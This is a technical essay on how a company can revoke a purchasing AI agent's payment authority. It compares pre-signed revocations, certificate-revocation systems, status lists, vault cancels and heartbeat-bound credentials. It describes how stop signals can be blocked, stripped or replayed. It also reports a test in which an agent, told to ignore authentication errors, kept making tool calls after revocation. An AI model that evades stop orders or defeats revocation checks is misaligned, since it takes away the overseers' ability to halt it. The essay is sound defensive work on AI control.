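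If the company wants to raise the payment limit from $200 to $500 on 1 September 2027, it needs a new root delegation, and it should sign the replacement revocation before making the change.

| Date | What the company does | What the holders can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | The director signs the new root and its revocation, and an engineer tests the revocation | The old root |
| 18 August | The holders receive new shares and keep the old ones | Both roots |
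| 1 September | The agents switch to the new root | Both roots |
| 2 September | Two holders rebuild the old revocation and publish it | The new root |
| 3 September | The holders destroy the old shares | The new root |

The company's software should not activate a new root until somebody has recorded a successful test of that root's revocation. If the director is leaving, the provider must keep the director's key until the old root has ended, because the old root's revocation depends on that key.

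**Publishing the old revocation on 2 September makes any leaked copies harmless.** This matters because nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Publishing it also tests the holders, the shares and the provider together without interrupting the agents, which have already moved to the new root. The holders should still destroy their old shares, because someone who mixes old and new shares in an emergency cannot rebuild the file.

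A root should have an end date even if its terms never need to change. Issuing new shares of the same revocation does not disable the old ones, so two former employees could combine theirs years later. Replacing the root every year keeps that risk from building up.

### When to use a live revoke-only key

The four steps are manageable for one agent whose root changes once a year. A company with 40 agents and monthly root changes would need 480 new revocations a year. Replacing one revoke-only key every three months, as Optimism planned, would take four operations a year.

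| | Pre-signed revocation | Live revoke-only key |
|---|---|---|
| After the company replaces a root | The director must sign another revocation | The key still works if the provider lets it cover the new root |
| Date and reason | Chosen before the emergency | Accurate on the day |
| What a thief can do | Stop one root once | Stop every root the key covers, repeatedly, until the provider removes the key |
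| What the provider must support | The director's key | An additional key with limited powers |

Lido has moved in a similar direction with the controls that pause its own contracts. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a panic button that works once and has an expiry date. The last ones listed were due to expire in September and December 2026. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the permanent successor, which doesn't need to be redeployed every year. It lets committees pause particular contracts, once each, until Lido's voters reappoint them. A committee must also send a signed check-in, currently at least once a year, or it loses this power. The check-in gives the committee practice and shows that it can still use its keys.

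A live key can also stop working. Lido warns that an upgrade or a permission change can remove CircuitBreaker's ability to pause a contract, and that CircuitBreaker does not check for this when voters appoint a committee. The purchasing company would still need an inventory and regular tests to make sure its provider accepts the key for every current root.

The main argument against the delegate's key is that it could be stolen. If the company issued a new root after a false stop, the thief could revoke that too. If the provider waits a week before removing a delegate's key, to guard against someone who has stolen the director's key, a thief with the delegate's key could keep the agents halted all week. The company could shorten this by letting the provider remove the key immediately when both the director and the delegate ask.

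A live key is better when roots change often, the company has many agents, and the provider can restrict the key to revocation. A pre-signed file is better when the root is stable or the provider recognises only the director's key. If the provider supports both, the company can use the key for ordinary emergencies and leave a split revocation with outside holders in case the delegate loses the key.

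## Delivering the revocation to every service that must obey it

Two holders have combined their shares, and an on-call engineer now has a signed file that can stop the purchasing agent. The payment provider will keep making the agent's payments until it receives the file or learns of the stop some other way.

Anyone can deliver the file, so the engineer can submit it directly while the monitoring firm sends a copy over its own network and a supplier passes on another. If each route fails in 10% of emergencies, independently of the others, all three fail in only 0.1%. An attacker inside the company's network might block the engineer, but would also have to block the monitoring firm and the supplier to stop the revocation from arriving.

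But all three routes end at the same provider. If its intake system is down in 2% of emergencies, 2.1% of the company's stops fail with three routes, and 2% still fail with a hundred. Extra relayers also don't help if the provider receives the file and ignores it.

A provider that accepts revocation files from anyone will receive junk. It can discard files that name an unknown delegation before checking any signatures, and one processor core can check thousands of signatures a second. The provider should limit how many files each sender may submit, but not the total, because an attacker could use up a shared limit and block the genuine revocation.

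The web has the longest record of this last step. Issuers revoke bad website certificates, and browsers are the relying parties. In live measurements from 2022 and 2023, *Revocation Speedrun* (2023) found that people could detect a fraudulent certificate and get it revoked within 6.5 hours on average. But about 83% of the browsers and other clients observed ignored revocation status completely.

### Revocation lists and online checks

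The oldest method is a certificate revocation list, a signed file listing the serial numbers of all unexpired certificates that an issuer has revoked. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, examines a list that Let's Encrypt published on 22 April 2026. It had 1,562 entries, and the next edition was due on 1 May, so a browser could rely on the old copy for nine days. Browsers rarely downloaded such lists while connecting to a site, because users would have had to wait for the whole list when the browser needed the status of only one certificate.

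The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the issuer about a single certificate. The issuer returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This answer is generally an extract from the issuer's current list, and the one in APNIC's example was valid for seven days, so a browser may not learn of a revocation immediately. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) reports that when Firefox relied on OCSP, only 17% of its checks involved a live request, while 55% used an answer Firefox had stored earlier and 28% used one supplied by the website.

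OCSP also shows the issuer which sites a person visits. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and switched entirely to revocation lists. Cost was another reason. At its peak that year, the service received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 of those, and a donated content delivery network answered the rest.

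Agents would create much less traffic. The purchasing agent and its sub-agents together make one payment every 10 seconds, so a service handling 140,000 requests a second could check every payment for 1.4 million companies like this one. The privacy problem would remain, because whoever ran the service would see when each company's agents paid and through which provider.

### When nobody answers

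A browser that asks for a certificate's status and gets no reply can fail closed (refuse the connection) or fail open (continue anyway). Most browsers fail open on OCSP, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), a paper on how websites change hosts. This is reasonable because a browser that failed closed would lose access to every site whose certificate issuer had an outage.

Failing open lets an attacker defeat the check. Someone who impersonates a website with a stolen key can often interfere with the victim's network traffic. OCSP requests usually travel unencrypted, so the attacker can recognise and drop them. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Every browser tested in *Revocation Speedrun* had this weakness. Chrome had already abandoned OCSP checks in 2012.

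Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* reassured people who used its certificates outside browsers that most OCSP software would "fail open", so unanswered requests would not break their systems. The shutdown was painless partly because so little software required a response.

A payment provider has more reason than a browser to fail closed. A browser that refuses connections may cut its user off from much of the web, while a provider that refuses the purchasing agent's payments delays some office supplies. The provider can also allow a short grace period, for example by accepting a status report until it is five minutes old and then refusing payments. Brief outages then do no harm, and an attacker who blocks the reports gains at most five minutes, or $6,000 in payments. If the provider failed open, the attacker could spend $72,000 for every hour the block lasted.

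However, anyone who can knock out the status service for more than five minutes can cause a false stop for every agent that depends on it. A longer grace period reduces that risk but gives a hijacked agent more time to act. At $20 a second, each extra minute costs up to $1,200 in a real emergency.

### Stripping and old answers

A website can fetch the OCSP response for its own certificate and send both to the browser, a practice called stapling. The browser then doesn't have to query the issuer, so it avoids the wait and the issuer doesn't see who is visiting the site. An agent could similarly present its delegation with a recent signed report that the delegation is still valid.

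A thief with a website's private key can attach no answer and hope that the browser accepts the certificate without one, or can attach a "good" answer that the issuer signed before the revocation. *Revocation Speedrun* found that most issuers' answers remained valid for up to seven days. Among the clients that checked revocation, 35% could be made to accept a revoked certificate through stapling.

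OpenPGP has a similar problem, because a revocation is often distributed as an attachment to the key it cancels. Gillmor and Gallagher use the term "revocation stripping" for an attack in which someone deletes the revocation and passes on the key, which then looks valid. They conclude that a program needs a reliable channel for fetching revocations and a reliable place to store them. A hijacked purchasing agent could similarly present its delegation and leave out the revocation.

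A relying party can't check the signature on a message that never arrives, so it needs a rule to refuse when evidence is missing. The web had such a rule, OCSP Must-Staple. The issuer put a mark inside the certificate telling browsers to reject the certificate unless it came with a current OCSP response, and a thief could not remove the mark without invalidating the issuer's signature. Few sites used it. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that "a very small percentage" of its customers requested the mark and that all such requests would fail from 7 May 2025.

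The payment provider therefore has to consider two kinds of evidence, the revocations that people hand it and a regular status report.

| What the provider has | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A valid revocation, whatever the status report shows | Refuse the payment |
| A fresh report that the delegation has ended | Refuse the payment |
| A fresh report that the delegation is in force, and no revocation | Make the payment |
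| An old or missing report, and no revocation | Refuse the payment |

The first row applies when the engineer's revocation file reaches the provider before it reaches the status service. For a few minutes, the provider will hold a genuine revocation and a genuine status report that contradicts it. The provider should follow the revocation because it is permanent, while the report reflects only the information the service had when it signed the report.

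Schrock also warns against reports that are incomplete, dated in the future or "rolled-back", meaning someone has replaced a newer report with an older one. The provider can catch a rollback by remembering the date of the newest report it has seen and rejecting anything earlier.

### Putting every revocation in the browser

Firefox now avoids asking about individual certificates. Its developer, Mozilla, collects the revocations from all the main issuers and compresses them into a file that each browser downloads and searches privately. The system is called CRLite, and it works in four steps:

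1. Mozilla gathers the known certificates from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which issuers record what they issue, and finds out which ones the issuers have revoked.
2. It builds a compact test that flags every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake.
3. It runs all the valid certificates through that test, finds the mistakes and builds a second test that separates them from the revoked certificates.
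4. The browser applies both tests and treats a certificate as revoked only if both flag it.

The result is exact for every certificate that Mozilla knew about. Using data from November 2024, Schanck fitted the status of more than 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones into 6.7 megabytes. Grouping certificates by issuer helps reduce the size, because some issuers revoke far more often than others.

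*CRLite* reports that Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. Updates arrive every 12 hours and average 300 kilobytes a day, while the original revocation lists total 300 megabytes. Mozilla also planned to stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind, in Firefox 142. It has since worked on bringing CRLite to Android.

In the test version of Firefox, Schanck found that CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside the downloaded data, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded any. Schanck believes that most of the uncovered certificates were too new to be included, because CRLite has to allow for the time a public log may take to publish a certificate after accepting it. This would be a serious gap for agents, since a token that lasts an hour could expire before it ever appeared in such data.

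The schedule is also too slow for an agent that spends money. Schanck estimates how much each Firefox user would download if Mozilla published updates more or less often, with full copies less frequent on the slower schedules. The last column shows what the purchasing agent and its sub-agents could spend between updates if the payment provider followed the same schedule.

| Time between updates | Download per user per day | Maximum exposure |
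|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 493 kB | $432,000 |
| 12 hours | 279 kB | $864,000 |
| 24 hours | 193 kB | $1.7 million |
| 48 hours | 150 kB | $3.5 million |

Mozilla has to send revocation data to every Firefox user, so saving 200 kilobytes per user is worthwhile, but a payment provider needs only one copy for all its customers and can fetch it every minute.

Large incidents put more strain on the system. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many web servers, and Cloudflare estimated that distributing the resulting revocations added $400,000 to one issuer's monthly bandwidth bill. A flaw in a popular agent framework could likewise force thousands of companies to revoke their agents' authority on the same day.

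Schanck calculates how a mass revocation would affect the size of CRLite's data, using a hypothetical issuer with 180 million certificates. On an ordinary day, the issuer's revocations take up 0.29 megabytes. If it revoked half its certificates at once, they would take up 25.4 megabytes. In a more realistic case, a week-long error affects 14 million certificates. Grouping certificates by expiry date as well as by issuer would keep the total to 2.24 megabytes if the issuer revoked half of the affected certificates, and to 0.27 megabytes if it revoked them all. A partly revoked group needs more data because the file has to distinguish the revoked certificates from the valid ones. In a mass emergency, revoking every agent in an affected group may therefore take less data to communicate than revoking only the bad ones, though it causes more false stops.

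### A revoked certificate that three browsers accepted

In April 2026, APNIC obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test site, revoked it and confirmed that it appeared on the issuer's revocation list. Forty-eight hours later, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still connected to the site without a warning.

Chrome probably behaves this way because Google sends it a selected set of revocations, called a CRLSet, instead of the full list. According to a message from the Chrome team that Schanck cites, Chrome should block a certificate within 24 to 48 hours if its issuer gives a compromised key as the reason for revoking it, but APNIC does not mention giving any reason.

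Counts of the revoked certificates in Chrome's set differ widely. Schanck found 28,669 in October 2024, and Mozilla later put the number at 35,000. APNIC found only 1,081, but the public tool it used may not have read the whole set. Even Mozilla's count is only about 1% of all revocations.

Firefox's result is harder to explain, since CRLite should cover all revocations and update twice a day. The certificate was two days old, so the gap for new certificates may explain it, but APNIC did not identify the cause. Although one certificate cannot show how often browsers miss a revocation, this case shows why the purchasing company should use the dummy agent to test its stop at the payment provider instead of relying on the provider's description of its system.

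Chrome's selection also causes a problem for revocations signed in advance. The finance director left the reason blank, and a distributor that passed on only revocations marked "key compromise" would drop the file. Mozilla found that roughly half of all web revocations give no reason, and that some of these probably involve security problems the owners preferred not to disclose. The company should ask any status service it uses to pass on every valid revocation, whatever the reason.

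### Letting certificates run out

Revocation matters less for a certificate that expires soon. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, lists a default lifetime of 90 days and a six-day option for any customer. Let's Encrypt has offered 45-day certificates to early adopters since May 2026 and will begin changing its default in February 2027. By February 2028, none of its certificates will last longer than 45 days. An industry limit of 47 days takes effect on 15 March 2029.

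APNIC doubts that this will achieve much against attackers who need only minutes. The purchasing agent's figures support that view. An attacker who could use the agent's authority for 45 days could spend $78 million, and could still spend $10 million in six days.

An agent's token can last only minutes, because software renews it automatically. With five-minute tokens, the agents could spend at most $6,000 after the issuer stopped renewing them. Somebody still has to tell the issuer to stop, so the engineer should send the revocation to both the issuer and the payment provider.

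Very short lifetimes make the issuer's reliability more important. Adam Langley of Google, whom APNIC quotes, argued for certificates that last a few days partly because nobody would then notice if an issuer went down for six hours. With five-minute tokens, an outage that long would halt the purchasing agent for almost all of it.

### Public logs that anyone can post to

The closest thing on the web to a relayable, pre-signed revocation is the postcertificate, which Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson (2022) propose in *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*. An issuer could sign this special copy of each certificate and give it to the certificate's owner. Anyone who holds the copy could later submit it to one of the public logs. Issuers would have to watch the logs and revoke any certificate whose postcertificate appeared there.

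The owner therefore does not need to reach the issuer in an emergency. The design also avoids the misleading January date on the finance director's file, because a postcertificate takes effect by default when someone submits it. An owner who wants to state a reason could ask the issuer for several versions and publish the one that fits.

Korzhitskii and colleagues recommend sending the postcertificate to several logs with different operators, since one log might reject or omit it. A log that accepts a submission returns a signed, timestamped receipt. If the entry never appears, the receipt proves that the log's operator broke a promise to include it. Anyone can also compare the logs with an issuer's published revocation statuses and show if the issuer acted late or not at all.

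This evidence helps hold people to account, but it doesn't stop the certificate from working. The issuer still has to act, and browsers still get the revocation through the usual lists. If a log takes an hour to publish an entry, the issuer takes another hour to respond, and browsers update every 12 hours, the stop window is 14 hours. In that time, the purchasing agents could spend about $1 million. A payment provider that read the logs itself could avoid 13 of those hours.

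### Lists, pushed events and ledgers for agents

Three types of delivery are available for agents' credentials, and they fail in different ways.

A token status list is a row of bits, with one or more bits for each token. When the issuer creates a token, it records the token's position in the list inside the token. To revoke the token, the issuer changes the bits at that position and signs the whole list again. A fresh list is also evidence that the other tokens are still valid, which a collection of separate revocations does not provide. Changing any entry invalidates the signature, so an attacker who wants to hide a revocation has to block the list or replay an old one.

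These lists are small. In a simulation by Schanck, a row of a million bits with 1% of them marked as revoked compressed to about 13 kilobytes. A provider that fetched it every minute would download 18 megabytes a day. However, only the list's publisher can change the bit. If the publisher is offline or an attacker controls it, the engineer's signed file has no effect on the list, so the provider should also accept the file directly.

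Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a sender messages a receiver only when something changes. A working connection can deliver a stop within seconds. Silence can mean either that nothing has changed or that the connection has broken, so the framework lets the receiver request a test message to find out. The sender and receiver must set up their connection beforehand, so a passing supplier cannot use the framework to relay the engineer's file.

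Public ledgers accept messages from anyone who pays the fee, and they permanently record the order in which messages arrived. On Bitcoin, a new block of transactions appears about every 10 minutes on average, but about one wait in 20 lasts longer than half an hour, which makes it hard to tell a slow network from a blocked connection. An hour without a block happens by chance every few days, so a provider that wanted to avoid frequent false stops would have to wait about two hours before refusing payments.

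The table compares the three for the purchasing agent, assuming that the provider fetches the status list every minute and rejects lists more than five minutes old, and that a pushed event takes 10 seconds.

| Route | Spending before a normal stop | Spending if an attacker blocks the route | Work for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token status list | Up to $1,200 | Up to $6,000 | One small download a minute |
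| Pushed event | About $200 | No limit, unless the provider tests the connection | One message per stop, plus tests |
| Bitcoin ledger | About $12,000 on average | Up to $144,000 | Reading every block |

The best arrangement is probably to push an event for speed and use a status list as a backup. The agent then usually stops within seconds. If the event doesn't arrive, the provider learns of the revocation from the next list, and if that list doesn't arrive either, the provider refuses payments after five minutes. A ledger is too slow to be the main route for an agent that spends this quickly, but it could serve as a public record that the company published its revocation.

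None of these limits helps if the issuer allows relying parties to use an out-of-date status list. Letting them keep a list for 12 hours exposes the company to $864,000 in payments, even if everything works as intended.

### Cancelling a payment before a deadline

In the cases so far, the agent's actions take effect at once and the revocation tries to catch up. Bitcoin vaults reverse this by making each withdrawal wait. Revault, an open-source vault design first described in 2020, works roughly as follows:

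1. When money enters the vault, its owners sign a cancel transaction in advance. Only then do they sign the transaction that allows their staff to begin a withdrawal.
2. A member of staff begins a withdrawal, which is visible on the blockchain and starts a waiting period.
3. Programs called watchtowers compare the withdrawal with the owners' rules.
4. If it breaks a rule, any watchtower can broadcast the cancel transaction, which sends the money back to the vault.

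Anyone with a copy of the cancel transaction can run a watchtower, and one honest watchtower with a working connection is enough. A watchtower cannot steal the money, but it can block a legitimate withdrawal, so it is a trigger holder until it broadcasts the transaction. Ordinary Bitcoin nodes then relay the transaction. They also enforce it, because once it is in a block, the withdrawal can no longer spend the same coins. A relying party that never receives the message is much less of a problem here than on the web.

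The cancel transaction still has to get into a block before the waiting period ends, and blocks have limited space. Miners, who assemble the blocks, generally choose the transactions with the highest fees for their size. If the owners signed the cancel in January with a fee that was generous at the time, and the going rate is five times higher in June, the transaction could sit unconfirmed until the thief is free to take the money. Many computers may not relay a transaction at all if its fee is too low.

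Revault had the owners sign the cancellation in a way that lets whoever broadcasts it add bitcoin to raise the fee. Each watchtower then needs its own bitcoin, and one with an empty wallet may fail to stop a theft. An attacker can also strike when fees are high.

The problem gets worse when many vaults need to cancel together. A block holds about a million bytes, as Bitcoin counts them. If each cancel takes 300 bytes and nobody else uses the space, about 3,300 fit in one block and about 120,000 fit in a six-hour waiting period. A flaw that let attackers start withdrawals from 200,000 vaults at once would leave at least 80,000 withdrawals uncancelled at the deadline. The watchtowers would also be bidding against one another, so a reserve that covers a cancel on a busy day might not cover one in a crisis.

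The purchasing company can adopt the waiting period without the fees. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent at 11:55, the engineer publishes the revocation at noon, and the payment provider learns of it at 12:05. If the provider captures payments immediately, the attacker gets 10 minutes of spending, or $12,000. If it holds each payment for 15 minutes and checks for a revocation before capturing it, the first bad payment is not due until 12:10, so the attacker gets nothing.

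This kind of hold needs a provider that doesn't charge for revocations or make them wait behind ordinary requests, since either would recreate Bitcoin's problem. It also works only for actions that can wait, such as ordering office supplies. A 15-minute delay would make an agent that trades shares or answers urgent messages much less useful.

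## Stopping the agent when a signal fails to arrive

An attacker can keep the purchasing agent running by blocking a revocation before it reaches the payment provider. With a dead-man switch, the agent's authority lapses unless the company keeps renewing it with heartbeats, which are short, signed, dated messages. The company stops the agent by no longer sending heartbeats, and an attacker who blocks them also stops the agent.

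The drawback is that the provider cannot tell why the heartbeats ended. The agent loses its authority whether the cause was a decision to stop, a cut cable or a crashed server.

A provider that refuses payments once its status list is five minutes old already has a slow dead-man switch. Heartbeats can shorten the limit to seconds, and the agent can carry them, so the provider doesn't need to fetch anything.

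### Leases and exchange timers

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited rights, called leases, for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If a computer crashes while holding a lease, the others wait only until it expires, so short leases keep the delay small. The guarantee covers computers that crash or go silent, but not ones that break the protocol's rules. A hijacked agent might carry on after its lease expires, so the service that receives its requests has to enforce the time limit.

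Cryptocurrency exchanges offer traders a simpler version, because a trader's software may crash and leave orders open while prices move. Kraken, for example, lets the software start a countdown that cancels every order in the account if it reaches zero. Kraken recommends a 60-second countdown, reset every 15 to 30 seconds so that a brief disconnection doesn't cancel the orders. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* recommends the same countdown, reset every 15 seconds.

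The countdown can also cancel orders when nothing is wrong on the trader's side. If Kraken's trading engine goes down while a countdown is running, it cancels the orders when it comes back. Kraken therefore advises traders to turn the countdown off before scheduled maintenance, and a trader who forgets to turn it on again afterward has no protection.

### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, by Deochake (2026) of the security company SentinelOne, applies the idea to AI agents that create sub-agents. The protocol is meant to stop "zombie agents", sub-agents that keep using valid credentials after somebody shuts down their parent.

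Suppose the purchasing company runs a small heartbeat service and makes it the parent of the purchasing agent and both sub-agents. The protocol then works in four steps:

1. The heartbeat service derives a private key for each agent from a secret of its own and the agent's name. It also gives each agent a credential that contains a fingerprint of the service's public heartbeat key combined with the agent's name.
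2. Every 10 seconds, the service signs a heartbeat with a key that it uses for nothing else. The signature covers the number of the current 10-second period. The service sends the heartbeat, which is about 168 bytes long, to all three agents.
3. When an agent wants to make a payment, the payment provider sends it a random number. The agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, using its own key.
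4. The provider checks that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old and that the service signed it. It then checks that the fingerprint in the credential matches, and that the agent signed the proof.

The provider needs only a clock and a stored copy of the service's public key, so it can make these checks while cut off from the company. The random number prevents a thief from reusing an old proof, and the fingerprint prevents an agent from using heartbeats from a different parent. A thief who copies an agent's key and its latest heartbeat can impersonate the agent until that heartbeat goes stale, or for longer if the thief keeps getting new ones.

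The company runs the heartbeat service on a machine that the purchasing agent cannot reach. If the agent were instead the parent of its own sub-agents and sent them heartbeats itself, ending its process would cut them off, but a hijacked agent that was still running could keep sending heartbeats.

### The 40-second limit

Deochake proves that an agent's last successful request comes no later than this after the heartbeats end:

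freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

The freshness window is the maximum age of a heartbeat that the provider will accept. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a freshness window of 30 seconds, which gives a limit of 40 seconds plus any clock error.

Suppose the service sends a heartbeat at noon and an engineer shuts the service down a moment later. The provider counts age in whole 10-second periods, so it accepts that heartbeat until 12:00:40. If the engineer had waited until 12:00:09, the heartbeat would have expired 31 seconds after the shutdown. During the longest possible delay, 40 seconds, the purchasing agent and its sub-agents can make four payments worth $800.

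This scheme depends on the provider's clock rather than its network connection. If the clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds and the exposure to $1,400. If it runs 40 seconds fast, even a new heartbeat looks too old and the provider refuses every payment. Deochake notes that clocks synchronised over a network normally stay within a tenth of a second, so ordinary drift is a minor problem, but an attacker who can set the provider's clock back is a more serious one.

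The limit applies to requests, so the provider needs to check the heartbeat again when it captures a payment already in its queue, just as it needs to check again for a revocation. The heartbeat service could send the provider its own copies of the heartbeats for this check.

### What Deochake's tests found

Deochake tested the protocol on one workstation. The tests with real agents used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents reviewed code, queried databases and ran commands in a sandbox. At the recommended setting, access ended 39.2 seconds after the heartbeats stopped.

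In a test with a 20-second limit, Deochake killed the parent of five working agents. The agents completed another 48 tool calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they completed 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake recorded, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the limit reduced the number of calls only by cutting the agents off sooner.

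Deochake also gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. Protected only by guardrails, which inspect an agent's prompts and outputs, the agent completed 20 tool calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still followed the instruction and attempted 10 calls, but all failed. Deochake's headline result of zero tool calls after revocation comes from this test and counts only calls made after the last heartbeat had gone stale.

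The largest test with real models had 49 agents in four levels. Deochake killed the one at the top, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. Agents at the bottom lost access no later than those near the top, so the delay did not build up across levels. In a separate stress test, an agent two levels down lost access after 8.16 seconds, which exceeded the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the overrun is too small to matter for most purposes.

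The protocol raised the total running time across five tasks by only 0.71%, from 19.56 seconds to 19.70, because the model took far longer to reply than the software took to check signatures.

### Where the 90-fold improvement comes from

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most access tokens. The figure compares 40 seconds with the 3,600 seconds a one-hour token lasts if nobody revokes it and no service checks whether it is still valid. The comparison is fair for the many companies that wait for tokens to expire, but the purchasing company has better alternatives.

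| Method | Stop window if messages arrive | Stop window if an attacker blocks them |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token left to expire | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Status list, fetched every minute and refused after five | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Pushed revocation | 10 seconds | No limit, unless the provider tests the connection |
| Heartbeats at the recommended setting | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

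Heartbeats are 7.5 times faster than five-minute tokens, but a pushed revocation is four times faster than heartbeats when it arrives. Deochake gives a time of an hour or more for status lists when the provider has lost its connection, which assumes that the provider keeps trusting its old copy. Heartbeats are most useful when an attacker or an outage has cut the provider off, because they are then the only method in the table that stops the agents in under a minute.

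### Faults that heartbeats do not stop

Heartbeats don't stop a faulty agent if nobody notices the fault. If the purchasing agent starts ordering 4,000 chairs, the heartbeat service keeps sending messages until somebody turns it off. Deochake states that the total exposure is the time taken to detect the fault plus the stop window. If detection takes an hour, the company can lose $72,000 before the 40-second stop window begins, and at most another $800 during it.

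The company could make heartbeats depend on a check of the agents' behaviour. For example, the service could send each heartbeat only if a monitoring program had recently reported normal spending. If the monitor crashed, the agents would then stop instead of running unwatched, but the monitor would also be another source of false stops.

Messages from the agent itself are no substitute for this signal. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting agents' status, has a server mark an agent as unreachable after 2.5 missed intervals, since a failed agent may be unable to report its own failure. This is useful for monitoring, but a hijacked agent can keep reporting indefinitely.

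A stolen parent key is worse, because the thief can sign valid heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake proposes keeping the key inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to let software use a key without being able to copy it. The protocol derives the heartbeat key from the parent's identity key, so the enclave has to protect both. If a thief gets the key anyway, the company has to send every provider a message to stop accepting it, and an attacker can block those messages.

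Deochake also excludes denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service or cut it off, from the threat model. The proof therefore bounds how long agents can act after a stop order, but not how often they will stop when nobody wants them to.

### When a whole fleet stops

Scattered heartbeat losses cause few false stops. Deochake simulated 100 agents with 10% of their heartbeats going missing, which is extreme for a connection inside a data centre. Only 0.15% of legitimate requests failed, mainly because an agent that has a heartbeat must miss four in a row before it loses access. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut the rate to 0.01%. The purchasing agent and its sub-agents make 8,640 payments a day, so about 13 would be refused each day with one route and about one with two, and the scheduler can retry them.

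Those figures assume that each heartbeat has an independent chance of arriving. Deochake also simulated a network in which agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents had no path to the source, so those agents failed continually no matter how reliable the individual connections were. Forwarding to five others removed the problem.

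AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a much larger false stop in September 2015. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, storage servers in its DynamoDB database had to confirm regularly which data they were responsible for, and any server that got no answer in time stopped accepting requests. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers*, names Netflix among the companies affected.

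A brief network fault at 2:19 a.m. caused many servers to send requests to the same service at once. The service slowed down, more servers timed out, and their retries kept it overloaded. Servers unaffected by the original fault then failed their own routine renewals. About 55% of customers' requests were soon failing, and AWS did not restore normal service for most customers until 7:10 a.m.

Deochake's design avoids part of this problem because the heartbeat service signs one message per interval, however many agents it serves, and can send it without waiting for requests. If a company made its agents fetch heartbeats instead, they could still overload the service after an interruption.

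A single heartbeat service is also an attractive target. If it supports all 40 of a company's agents, an attacker who knocks it offline can stop them all in 40 seconds without stealing a key. A backup service reduces that risk, but it needs a copy of the signing key or a second key that providers accept, which gives attackers another place to steal a key from.

AWS responded to the 2015 outage partly by planning to divide the overloaded service into many smaller ones, each responsible for some of the servers. The purchasing company could run a separate heartbeat service for each group of agents. The failure of one service would then stop fewer agents, without changing the stop window.

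### Buffers and grace periods

AWS also gave its servers more time to wait for an answer. With heartbeats, allowing agents to go longer without a signal also delays a real stop, because they can keep working for up to that long after an operator tries to stop them.

Deochake describes two ways to add time. The service can give agents a buffer of heartbeats for future periods, or the provider can allow a grace period after a heartbeat would normally go stale. The table adds each to the recommended setting.

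| Arrangement | Longest stop window | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended setting | 40 seconds | $800 |
| Buffer of three future heartbeats | 70 seconds | $1,400 |
| Grace period of one minute | 100 seconds | $2,000 |
| Enough grace to outlast the 2015 AWS outage | 4 hours 51 minutes | $349,000 |

Sending heartbeats by two routes also reduces false stops. Deochake writes that all these measures do so "without weakening safety", but that is true only of the two routes. A grace period lengthens the stop window, by Deochake's own formula. For the buffer, Deochake argues that the parent can cancel unused heartbeats by changing its heartbeat key, but the provider would have to learn the new key, and the protocol was supposed to work without such a message. In the simulation with 10% loss, a buffer of three heartbeats and a second route each reduced false refusals to 0.01%, so the company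 should choose the second route.

No reasonable grace period would cover an outage of several hours. The company should set the grace period to cover short interruptions and accept that the agent will stop during long ones.

The provider can also vary the window with the size of the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may act on whose behalf, lets the maximum age of evidence depend on the risk of the transaction. Suppose the provider accepts heartbeats for 40 seconds for any payment, and for five minutes for payments of $20 or less. After a stop, the agents could make four payments of $200 and then 26 payments of $20, for a total of $1,320. A five-minute window for every payment would expose the company to $6,000. Under either rule, small payments would continue through a short outage.

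### Pausing when the signal is lost

A false stop does less damage if the agent can resume where it left off. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for agents that launch jobs on supercomputers. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the system. Each part of a job has a supervising program, which freezes the work when its lease lapses and resumes it when a new lease arrives. The supervisor kills the work only on stronger grounds, such as evidence that somebody has tampered with the machine's security device.

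Metere's system requires no lease for actions that can be undone. Under a similar rule, the purchasing agent could keep comparing prices while no signal was arriving, but could not pay for anything.

A machine that goes too long without a lease permanently loses its place, but Metere prevents an outage of the lease-granting computers from causing this. It measures the time in blocks, which are batches of records that those computers approve together about once a second. If the computers stop working, no new blocks appear and the count stops. The jobs stay frozen and can resume when the computers recover.

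Adding more of these computers does not always make renewals more reliable. With two or three, all of them have to agree on each block, so if any one fails, every renewal stops. Metere's system can keep running after losing one only if it has at least four. In one live run, the system added a third computer before that computer's software was ready, and renewals stopped until it came online.

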